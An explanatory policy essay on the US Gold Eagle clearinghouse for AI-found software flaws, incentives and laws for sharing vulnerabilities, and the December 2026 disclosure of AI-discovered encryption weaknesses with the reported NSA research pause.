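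The White House declined to name the member companies, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). Officials described them only as critical infrastructure companies, such as banks and utilities, and "open-source software partners". Open-source software is code that anyone can read and reuse, and volunteers maintain much of it. Developers of open-source AI models were also expected to take part, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Among the frontier developers, Anthropic has said it will participate, and officials said they would use Mythos to look for flaws.

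Joining Gold Eagle is voluntary, and the group cannot order a company to fix anything. Cybersecurity Dive noted that anyone can report a flaw to it through a website called VINCE. The CERT Coordination Center, a federally funded team at Carnegie Mellon University, runs the site. CISA already used VINCE for flaws that people find, and in August it told researchers to keep reporting those in the usual way.

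SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that, at the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day or how it would protect the reports. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that officials were still building a system to send out details of flaws without leaking them. The system needs to be secure because a list of serious, unfixed flaws would be extremely useful to a hostile state. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, asked why hackers would attack a thousand software projects separately if they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place".

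### Merging duplicate reports

Many companies use similar models to examine the same popular software, so they often find the same flaws. CISA says Gold Eagle removes duplicate reports, but it has not explained how. Analysts normally compare the product, version and faulty code in two reports, then check whether one repair would fix both problems. Two reports can look quite different but have the same cause, for example if one describes a crash and the other a leaked password.

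Software can group reports that likely describe the same flaw, but a person should probably confirm the matches. Missing a duplicate wastes an hour of a maintainer's time, while wrongly merging reports of two different flaws may leave one of them unfixed.

Gold Eagle is also supposed to stop members from searching the same software twice. Moussouris doubts this will achieve much, because researchers around the world will keep searching whatever they like. She thinks coordinating the government's own agencies is a more realistic aim.

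### One flaw from discovery to repair

In a hypothetical case, a bank asks Mythos to examine an open-source library that unpacks compressed files. The model finds that the library accepts a file's stated size without checking it. An attacker could therefore send a file with a false size, overwrite part of the computer's memory and take control. A second AI agent builds such a file to prove that the attack works. One of the bank's engineers repeats the test and sends the result to VINCE.

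Two days later a water company reports that the same library keeps crashing. Gold Eagle's software traces both reports to the same line of code, and an analyst merges them and moves the merged report up the queue. It is more useful than either original because the bank showed how serious the flaw is and the water company showed that the library runs in equipment that controls pumps.

The analyst then contacts the two volunteers who maintain the library. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes a flaw after 45 days, even if no repair exists. The volunteers finish a repair in ten days with help from Gold Eagle's engineers. Companies that build the library into their own products receive the repair early under an embargo, a promise to say nothing until an agreed date. The notice carries an amber label under the Traffic Light Protocol.

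On day 30 everyone publishes together. The bank updates its systems that night, but the pump manufacturer has to test the new version on its equipment first, and the water company does not install it until day 75. Until then, the water company might block the attack by other means. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), OpenAI and Cisco have released a free Linux tool called Shirudo, which blocks the particular behaviour that a flaw depends on and does not require a restart.

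The gap between day 30 and day 75 is dangerous because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. With AI, they can turn a newly disclosed flaw into an attack within minutes. A leak before day 30 would be worse. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes two broken embargoes in one week of October. Details of one flaw appeared on a public forum a day early, and a batch of Linux flaws went to a public mailing list instead of the private one.

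Waiting is also risky, because an attacker may find the same flaw independently. In a case that Amazon investigated, AI agents run by a hacker with links to China spent nearly a full day failing to break into university servers, then discovered an unknown flaw in an open-source medical-imaging program and got in. The NSA might also want to use a flaw that it learns about through Gold Eagle. The government would then have to choose between getting the flaw fixed and keeping it secret, which is known as an equities decision.

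### Why companies keep findings to themselves

The hypothetical bank used the library and wanted the flaw fixed, so it had a good reason to report it. A company has less reason to share a discovery that mainly helps its competitors.

In a hypothetical example, three rival AI developers have each learned of a different trick for hijacking AI agents and have already protected themselves against it. A developer that reports its trick loses 3 units in staff time, legal advice and embarrassment, and spares each of its two rivals a loss of 2. The group is 1 unit better off, but the developer that reported gets none of the benefit.

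| Developers that report | Result for each one that reports | Result for each one that keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | −3 | 2 |
| Two | 2 − 3 = −1 | 4 |
| All three | 4 − 3 = 1 | – |

If all three developers report, each loses 3 and gains 4, for a net gain of 1. But whatever the others do, a developer is better off by 3 if it doesn't report. All three have this incentive, so none of them reports and none gains anything.

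The economists Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn found the same problem in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), which models how much companies choose to spend on protection. In the model, sharing information let each company reach a given level of security for less money, but each was tempted to benefit from the others' spending while withholding its own information. The economists concluded that sharing needs an added incentive. They also showed that companies that share will spend less on their own security, so sharing can leave them less secure overall.

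A law that protects companies from lawsuits can lower the cost of reporting a flaw. In the example, if legal risk accounts for 2 of the total cost of 3, protection would reduce the cost to 1, but a purely selfish developer would still not report the flaw.

A small group can do better by expelling members that never contribute. A developer that keeps quiet while the other two report gains an extra 3 immediately but, once expelled, loses 1 in every later round, so it is worse off after four such rounds. Expulsion might work in the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members have a private channel for sharing threats and flaws, but it would not work well for Gold Eagle. Everyone can use a repair once it is public, and withholding warnings from a hospital because it had reported nothing would defeat the group's purpose.

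### The Glasswing confidentiality terms

In May 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive about Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Mythos. He said its non-disclosure agreement stopped members from telling other organisations about the critical flaws they found. He argued that a large hospital should be able to warn smaller ones that used similar software.

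Anthropic then added exceptions that let members share information about urgent threats with trusted partners, according to *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026). Gottheimer also asked OpenAI and other developers with similar programmes to allow sharing, including with intelligence agencies.

This is Gottheimer's account, and he did not quote the original terms or the exceptions. Anthropic could reasonably have wanted some secrecy, since every extra person who knows about an unrepaired flaw might leak it. But a general ban was a poor way to prevent leaks, because members could have told a hospital to disconnect a system without explaining how to attack it. The ban would also have let only Anthropic see what all the members had found, which would have given a lot of power to the company that sells the tool. The exceptions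 fixed the worst of the problem, though members still have to judge which threats are urgent and whom to trust.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The main American law meant to encourage sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It shares its initials with CISA, the agency, which Congress created three years later. Nobody has to share anything under the Act, but it protects companies that do in four main ways:

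- Nobody can successfully sue a company for sharing information about cyber threats if it follows the Act's rules.
- Competitors can exchange such information for security purposes without breaking antitrust law.
- Regulators cannot use what a company shares to punish its lawful activities.
- Members of the public cannot obtain the information through freedom-of-information requests.

The Act covers software flaws as well as traces of attackers. However, it protects only the sharing of this information, so customers could still sue a company whose careless code let hackers in.

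In return, the company must check what it plans to share and remove anything that it knows identifies a particular person and that is not directly related to the threat. In the invented example, the water company could send the file that crashed its system but should delete an unrelated customer's name from it. This duty is fairly weak because it covers only what the company knows to be personal. Federal agencies must also remove such information and limit how long they keep it. They may use what they receive for some purposes besides cyber-security, such as preventing a death or prosecuting espionage and the theft of trade secrets.

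Lawyers are less sure how fully the Act covers Gold Eagle. To be protected from lawsuits under the Act, companies generally have to send information to the government through a Department of Homeland Security channel, but the Treasury manages Gold Eagle. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, recommends that companies get legal advice if they are unsure and suggests that contracts might fill any gaps in protection.

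In early December 2026 the Act was still in force but due to expire on the 11th. It first expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it through short extensions. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it to 2035, and 35 business associations want the final version to include this extension, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate's draft has no such provision, The Record reported.

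Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long-term renewal of the Act. He wants the law to forbid officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains. Such pressure is a real issue, but the Act has little to do with it.

A senior White House official said Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Act. But Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat intelligence, had not seen "too much change" in sharing during the year of short extensions, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. His alliance would benefit from renewal, so his admission that little had changed is fairly convincing. He also wanted Congress to update the Act to cover distillation.

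### What other countries do

Australia has a narrower protection that does not expire. Since 2024, the law has limited how the government can use information about a cyber incident that a company volunteers to ASD, the signals-intelligence agency. ASD can use it to help the company and warn others, but regulators generally cannot use it against the company in civil cases. Regulators can still investigate and obtain the same facts in other ways. ASD also runs a platform that automatically exchanges threat indicators with companies.

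Britain's National Cyber Security Centre offers a free service called Early Warning, which alerts organisations to possible attacks on their networks and weaknesses in them. It helps small companies that have nothing to report, but it does not give anyone a new reason to share information. In July 2026 the centre joined CISA, the NSA and Dutch and Japanese agencies in publishing guidance on disclosing flaws, according to Inside Privacy. Neither Britain nor Australia seems to have announced a clearinghouse like Gold Eagle.

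Since September 2026, the European Union has required manufacturers that sell digital products there, including British and American ones, to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. In the example of the three developers, a large enough fine would make staying silent cost more than reporting. But the duty does not cover a flaw that only a defender's AI model has found.

### A playbook and a proposed centre

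Gold Eagle deals with flaws in software, but a developer may also need to report an attack on its own AI systems. CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* for this in January 2025, after rehearsing two incidents with AI companies and other partners. The playbook lists what a company should report, such as how the attacker got in, which AI system was affected and who may see the information. It also explains how CISA will check a report, combine it with others and warn possible victims. Reporting is voluntary, and the playbook relies on the 2015 Act for legal protection. CISA also needs enough staff to do this work, and Daniel said the agency had been issuing fewer alerts because of cuts.

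In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed a more permanent body, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Banking, electricity and other industries already have such centres, where members exchange warnings. Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to set up the AI centre so that frontier developers and national security agencies can share threat intelligence with each other. They are especially concerned about secret tampering with models, which a clearinghouse for software flaws would probably miss. By December 2026 there was no public sign that the centre had opened.

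### More reports than repairs

Better sharing could add to the load on open-source developers, who say that a flood of AI-generated reports has already overwhelmed them, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Some of the reports are surprisingly accurate, and an accurate report creates more work than a false one because somebody has to write and test a repair. In March the security company Mandiant said that exploits for a flaw appeared an average of seven days before a repair did, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

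Many organisations are also slow to install available fixes. In a European survey described by Help Net Security, 45 per cent of IT service providers took more than three months to apply critical updates to critical systems. In another survey, nearly half of security teams at large companies closed or downgraded reports without fully checking them, and blamed a lack of time.

Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, warned Congress in June that a team given thousands of flaws in no particular order will soon be overwhelmed (Joyce (2026), in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*). Gold Eagle could be most useful in setting priorities, because the government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting and could tell maintainers what to fix first. But the CERT Coordination Center does not have enough analysts for a programme of this size, according to Moussouris, and without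 more money its reports could wait for weeks or months.

Private organizations have started similar projects. The Linux Foundation runs one called Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and the security company Chainguard runs another called Athena. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding company Corridor, said these efforts made a government clearinghouse unnecessary. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, disagreed in part because he thought the government had an important role in telling people about flaws and what to do about them.

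In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations asked leading AI companies to give the defenders of critical infrastructure access to AI, money and training, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Volunteer maintainers need the same help, since an AI developer that sends them hundreds of reports gives them a lot of unpaid work. The developer could send a tested fix with each report, or pay someone to write one.

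The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws. The government does not appear to have published how many reports it has received, how many were duplicates or how many led to a repair. Moussouris urged officials to record a baseline immediately, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". The most useful figure would be the typical time from a report to an installed repair, compared with the time for similar flaws that never went through Gold Eagle.

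## The encryption weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

In 2026 researchers testing unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. Unlike an ordinary software flaw, these weaknesses cannot be repaired by updating a single program. The companies told the US government privately, and the public first learned of the findings on 2 December. By 6 December nobody who knew the details had said publicly which encryption methods were weak, how an attack would work or what it would cost.

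### Public-key encryption and its replacement

Ordinary encryption uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message, so both sides need the key beforehand. A shopper and an online shop that have never met don't share one. Public-key encryption gives the shop a pair of keys. The shop publishes the public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps the private key, which decrypts it. A private key can also produce a digital signature, which anyone can check with the public key. When a browser visits a website, it uses a signature to check that the site is genuine and public-key methods to agree on a secret key with it. Both sides then use that key with a faster ordinary cipher.

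RSA, the best-known public-key method, dates from 1977. In a toy version, the shop chooses two secret prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. It publishes 33 and the number 3. To send the number 4, a customer raises it to the power of 3, divides by 33 and sends the remainder. The shop raises what it receives to a secret power, 7, and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

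4³ = 64, remainder 31

31⁷ = 27,512,614,111, remainder 4

The shop used its two primes, 3 and 11, to calculate 7. It chose 7 because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. An eavesdropper who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can calculate 7 too. But a common type of RSA key has a 617-digit public number, and nobody has publicly shown how to split a well-chosen number of that size. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which needs shorter keys, relies on a different problem that is also easy in one direction and very hard in the other.

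In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. Nobody has built one, but NSA (2022) announced which quantum-resistant methods American national security systems would have to adopt. Two years later NIST, the American standards agency, approved its first standards for post-quantum cryptography. The main ones, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy in two dimensions and, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard in hundreds.

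The new methods can also help against an attack that needs no quantum computer, because they depend on different mathematics from RSA and elliptic curves.

### Who told whom, and when

Official and company documents establish that the two companies reported weaknesses and that the NSA acted on their reports, but the evidence that anyone paused research is weaker.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
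|---|---|---|
| Summer | Developers begin private talks with the administration about their progress | Press report that names no source |
| October | Anthropic puts some cryptography research on hold | One unnamed source |
| November | Google's cryptography research almost stops | Unnamed sources |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes separate papers on lattices | Company papers |
| 2 December | The NSA, three agencies jointly, and eight companies call for faster migration | Official and company texts |
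| 3 December | Britain confirms a new and valid discovery | Named official |
| 3 December | The press reports that the NSA requested pauses | Unnamed sources |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found and reported weaknesses | Company text |
| 6 December | The press reports that the NSA is considering rules for such research | Two unnamed sources |

The best first-hand account is the joint statement of 5 December, which Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI both published. The companies said that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately "in recent months", reported them promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They also said that the weaknesses had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't check how promptly they reported.

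In VandeHei's more alarming account, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This doesn't contradict the joint statement, since an attack that only a very rich organisation could afford is not an immediate threat to most people.

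### Two official statements on one day

On 2 December the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported both statements.

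The agencies' apparently mixed messages are compatible. Replacing encryption takes years, so a weakness that nobody can exploit yet may still require work now. The phrase "immediate and widespread" also allows for a threat that is immediate but narrow, such as a state spending heavily to attack a few valuable targets. But the agencies did not explain this, and their messages left even security experts struggling to judge the danger, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

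The joint statement also gave little practical detail. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* points out that the statement gave financial firms no timetable or technical requirements. The NSA's guidance was more specific but aimed mainly at government systems and contractors. It called for removing several methods that the government had not approved, some of which protect websites, software updates and cryptocurrencies.

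The guidance did not say that anyone had broken those methods, and it allowed larger versions of established ones, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. The NSA would be unlikely to allow this if it expected someone to break RSA of every size very soon. But its older rules already set 3,072 bits as the minimum for RSA, so the advice may not reflect the new findings.

Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the government in a two-sentence text, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026). The text did not mention any discovery, but Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something". *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. Cloudflare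 sells security services, but Prince's advice is the best public clue to which methods are weak.

Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms currently in use. He declined to name them or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The centre is part of GCHQ, so information that two American companies gave their government had reached a second signals-intelligence agency.

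Those who had not been told which encryption method was weak had to guess. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures to show who owns what, lost more than 20 per cent of its value in the week to 6 December. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained of having to make security decisions based on "whisper networks". He has a point, because a company that knew which method was weak could replace it first, while everyone else has to check everything.

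### Why the lattice papers are separate

Some of the confusion came from timing. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published research in which an unreleased Claude model found a theoretical quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the new standards that the NSA was telling people to adopt. Anthropic and OpenAI later said that the unpublished weaknesses were unrelated to this research, and Whitehouse said they were "not in the same ballpark".

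| | Published lattice papers | Unpublished findings |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mathematics behind the new standards | Some encryption now in use, but not the new standards |
| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Who can check the work? | Any cryptographer | Governments, and perhaps companies they have briefed |

Because Anthropic had published the lattice papers, specialists could explain their limits. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell University said that running the algorithm against lattice encryption would take unrealistic amounts of computing. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM thought others might improve the attack but saw a very large gap between theory and practice. Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, warned that companies that stopped migrating would be left with methods such as RSA, which take far less quantum computing to break.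 The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* collected their comments. Only the small group with access to the unpublished findings can assess them in this way.

In July, Anthropic described how its Mythos Preview model had improved the best attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method that human experts had examined for two years. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the estimated number of steps in an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. The company told HAWK's designers in June, gave the US government and industry partners advance copies, and then published everything, since nobody was using HAWK yet. It also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness in a system that people did use. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI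 had decided, at least for the time being, to tell the government about such a weakness and publish only the fact that it existed.

### Collecting data now to decrypt later

Spies can store encrypted messages they cannot read in the hope of decrypting them later. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023) warned that attackers could take sensitive information now and decrypt it with a future quantum computer, and in December 2026 the agency said that adversaries were already collecting such information. The NSA also stores encrypted messages. Its rules for handling intercepted messages, which Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, let it keep encrypted ones for as long as they are useful for codebreaking.

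Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple rule for deciding when to start migrating. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years that migration will take, and z the years until an attack becomes possible. Spies will be able to read some of the data too early if:

x + y > z

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, the hospital needs 5 years to replace its encryption, and an attack will be possible in 12. Some records will be at risk because 10 + 5 is more than 12, even though the hospital will finish migrating seven years before the attack is possible. A record it sends today is safe because it stops being sensitive in year 10. But a record it sends in year 4, still using the old encryption, must stay secret until year 14, and a spy who stored it can read it in year 12. The same is true of everything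 the hospital sends after year 2 until it finishes migrating in year 5, so it would have to migrate within two years to protect all its records.

AI may shorten z, the time until an attack becomes possible. If z is 6 years instead of 12, it is shorter than x, the time the records must stay secret, and even an overnight migration would come too late for some of them. Spies who have been collecting messages for the past four years would already hold some that they could read while the contents were still sensitive. The rule depends on an accurate estimate of z, and the people best placed to make one are now keeping their evidence secret.

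The risk to signatures depends on how long equipment stays in use. A satellite that accepts only updates signed with an old method would also accept forged ones once somebody could break that method. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that the NSA therefore told operators to prioritize the signatures that protect built-in software, because these may be impossible to change after purchase.

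Trump had already ordered federal agencies in June to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Their most important systems must use it for agreeing on keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031, and the rest must follow by 2035. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must also be quantum-resistant. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own migrations to take several more years, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Few hospitals could match that pace, and a patient's records will remain vulnerable until every organisation that sends them has migrated.

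### The reported pauses and proposed rules

*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says unnamed people told the *New York Times* that the NSA had made its request weeks before the public warning. The agency reportedly wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the NSA. Reuters then reported that Google had also paused its research at the NSA's request. VandeHei says the administration asked for a pause but that it is unclear whether every company agreed.

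The joint statement of 5 December did not mention a pause, and it described testing of models' cryptographic abilities in the present tense. Anthropic also published its lattice papers about a month or more after its pause reportedly began. Perhaps the request covered only some kinds of research, or let companies publish work they had already finished.

The NSA was also considering longer-lasting restrictions, two unnamed sources told Reuters. The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026) relays a report that the agency had shared three proposals with AI companies. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

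The first proposal would require government security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work. That would exclude most foreign researchers. It would also give the government influence over what cleared researchers publish, because those cleared for the most sensitive secrets must submit related writing for official review for life.

A second proposal would limit the ability of commercial models to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI have said that they are adding safeguards against helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, so they may already be doing part of this. But cryptographers test new algorithms by trying to break them, and a filter would have trouble distinguishing that research from a spy's attempt to break an existing algorithm.

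The NSA also wants to see any significant finding first. A few weeks' notice would resemble what Anthropic did with HAWK. But if the company also needed permission to tell anyone else, the agency would control who could defend themselves.

### Whether slowing the research would help

The best argument for restrictions is that an attack is much easier to steal than to invent. The idea behind one might fit in a few pages, and frontier developers probably can't keep out a determined state. A company that stops looking for attacks will have fewer that can be stolen. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would steal the work.

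Secrecy can also gain a lot of time. In 1974 IBM researchers designing an encryption standard knew of a powerful general attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. They made the standard resistant to it and, after talking to the NSA, kept the attack secret. Academic researchers did not publish it until 1990. Sixteen years would be enough for almost anyone to replace their encryption.

But that delay was unusually long. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, invented essentially the same method as RSA in 1973, and three academics in the United States independently invented it four years later. AI will probably shorten such delays. Christopher Soghoian, a cyber-security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that American ones could not, because nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point on 5 December, citing the cryptographer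 Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

The companies have a commercial interest in continuing, but the HAWK result supports their case. A foreign laboratory with a comparable model could afford many searches at $100,000 each. AISI found that downloadable models trail closed ones in hacking by only a few months. If the same is true in mathematics, a pause at American companies would gain months, while most organisations need years to migrate. Limits on commercial models might gain somewhat more time, because Chinese developers could no longer distil those abilities from them.

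A broad pause would also hold up research into weaknesses in the post-quantum standards, which the whole world is about to adopt. Defenders badly need to know about any serious weakness now, because it would be much worse to discover one after everyone had switched. Anthropic's lattice research looked for such weaknesses. It reduced confidence in one kind of lattice over the long term, but Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan thought it made "unstructured" lattices look more secure.

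Keeping the details of a working attack secret for a limited time is therefore easier to justify than stopping the research. The government could make this secrecy fairer to defenders by naming the weak methods soon, even if it withheld the mathematics. That would hint to foreign researchers where to look, but Prince had already publicly warned about RSA and elliptic curves.

### Equities decisions

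In 2017 the United States published its process for equities decisions, in which officials choose whether to disclose a weakness or exploit it in secret. An agency that finds or receives a previously unknown flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat tells the other agencies, and those with an interest have five working days to say whether they agree with the proposed decision. If they can't reach a consensus, a board votes. The board includes the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, as well as departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Energy, which care more about protecting companies. The rules favour disclosure in most cases, and the board reconsiders each flaw kept secret every year.

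Outsiders can see little of the results. The government said it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year but did not say how many it kept secret. The rules also exempt some flaws that agencies learn about under agreements with partners, and an AI company's confidential report might qualify. Flaws in NSA-approved cryptography go to the NSA, which then submits them for review. Britain's GCHQ has a similar process, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees it. The Canadian and Australian agencies have published principles for their decisions.

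These processes work better for flaws in software than for flaws in mathematics. Microsoft can repair a flaw in Windows in weeks, while millions of organisations may need to replace a weak encryption method. Full disclosure would help attackers for years before most defenders were ready. The government and the companies instead revealed only that a weakness existed. They have not said whether the board considered the case.

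Many cryptographers suspect, with reason, that the NSA would like to use what it has learned. A random-number generator that NIST standardised in 2006 very probably contained an NSA back door, and NIST withdrew it after the Snowden leaks. The NSA also reportedly used a serious Windows flaw for more than five years before telling Microsoft. Hackers then published the agency's tool for exploiting it, and North Korea used the tool in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

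Intelligence agencies do sometimes disclose flaws that would be valuable for spying. In January 2020 the NSA publicly reported one in how Windows checked elliptic-curve certificates. An agency that wanted only to exploit the new weaknesses would have been foolish to warn the world about them, because its targets could also switch to safer encryption.

But the NSA could honestly urge Americans to migrate and still use the weaknesses against foreigners who are slow to do so, or against messages it stored years ago. Anthropic and OpenAI may have given it that opportunity just by reporting the weaknesses. They could hardly have kept their findings from the government, which had to protect its own secrets, but they could ask for a formal equities decision and for a congressional committee to see the reasons for it.

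### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The American government has tried to restrict cryptography before. Until 1996 it classed encryption software as a munition, and companies could generally export only products with keys of up to 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the American version had 2⁸⁸ (about 3 followed by 26 zeros) times as many. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the weaker version in eight days.

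The government also promoted the Clipper chip, an NSA design for encrypted telephones that let officials obtain the keys. Few people bought it. Investigators pursued Phil Zimmermann, whose free encryption program had spread abroad, for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. In 1999 an appeals court panel ruled that source code was a form of speech and that the export licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The full court agreed to reconsider that ruling, but the government loosened the rules in 2000 before the court did so.

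Critics of the NSA's proposals can fairly cite this history as evidence that foreigners will write the software or do the mathematics anyway. It also shows that a bad rule can do harm for years. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the weak "export" keys of the 1990s.

The comparison is limited because the old rules kept strong encryption from ordinary people abroad, while the new ones would keep attacks from potential attackers. Delaying publication of an attack may protect a company's users, but limiting Netscape's keys to 40 bits did not protect its users. The clearance proposal is closest to the old controls because it would require government permission to do a kind of mathematics. Congress has never made cryptography secret from the moment it is created, as it did with nuclear weapon designs.

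### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration defended its approach on 5 December by citing a promise rather than a law. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the companies had to act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord", a two-page document that Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia had signed on 29 September.

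Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks. Companies should monitor what their models can do, have an internal team test that monitoring, hire an independent auditor and put a board committee in charge of the results. The first layer covers hacking risks, so testing a model's codebreaking ability fits it well. None of these layers requires a company to report mathematical discoveries to the NSA or stop research when an agency asks.

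The Accord created no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other, while House Speaker Mike Johnson described the commitments as voluntary (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Clayton's appeal to the Accord shows how an official can stretch a vague promise. If "act responsibly" includes following the NSA's advice on research, the companies have agreed to far more than outside audits.

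Clayton also leads the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's group on advanced AI. VandeHei infers that the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced Trump's choice, since the director of national intelligence oversees the agency. The appointment makes practical sense. VandeHei argues that only the NSA has the skill and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis. But the official who coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies also oversees the agencies that would gain most from keeping a weakness secret. A chair from the Commerce Department would have had a smaller conflict of interest, though less expertise.

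### When a request stops being voluntary

No public document shows that the NSA ordered anyone to pause. A request is voluntary if the company can refuse without losing something the government controls, but these companies had plenty to lose. The NSA labels models for the government's testing scheme, the Commerce Department could restrict Anthropic's models again, as it had in June, and Anthropic was still contesting the Pentagon's supply-chain label in court. Anthropic's lawyers would have been aware of these risks even if no NSA official mentioned them.

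In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court confirmed that officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it in order to suppress speech. To tell the difference, judges consider how the official worded the request, what power the official had, whether the company took it as a threat, and whether anyone mentioned consequences for refusing. Publishing mathematics is speech, so this test could apply here. The government's power over the companies would count against it. The NSA's wording might not, but only the agency and the companies know what it was.

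The companies may also have agreed willingly. They take the risk of theft seriously, and they support the call for faster migration. When a pause applies to all three rivals, none of them falls behind the others. Agreeing on a pause among themselves might have broken antitrust law, although an informal request from an agency does not necessarily protect them from antitrust liability either.

A formal order would in some ways have been better for the companies. Yahoo could challenge its surveillance order in a secret court, and Australian law separates requests for help from orders. An informal request has no end date, and a company cannot appeal it. The NSA could fix much of this by putting its requests in writing, limiting each one to a few months and sending copies to the congressional intelligence committees. A company that refused would then have a record to show a judge if it later had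 a licence problem or lost a contract.
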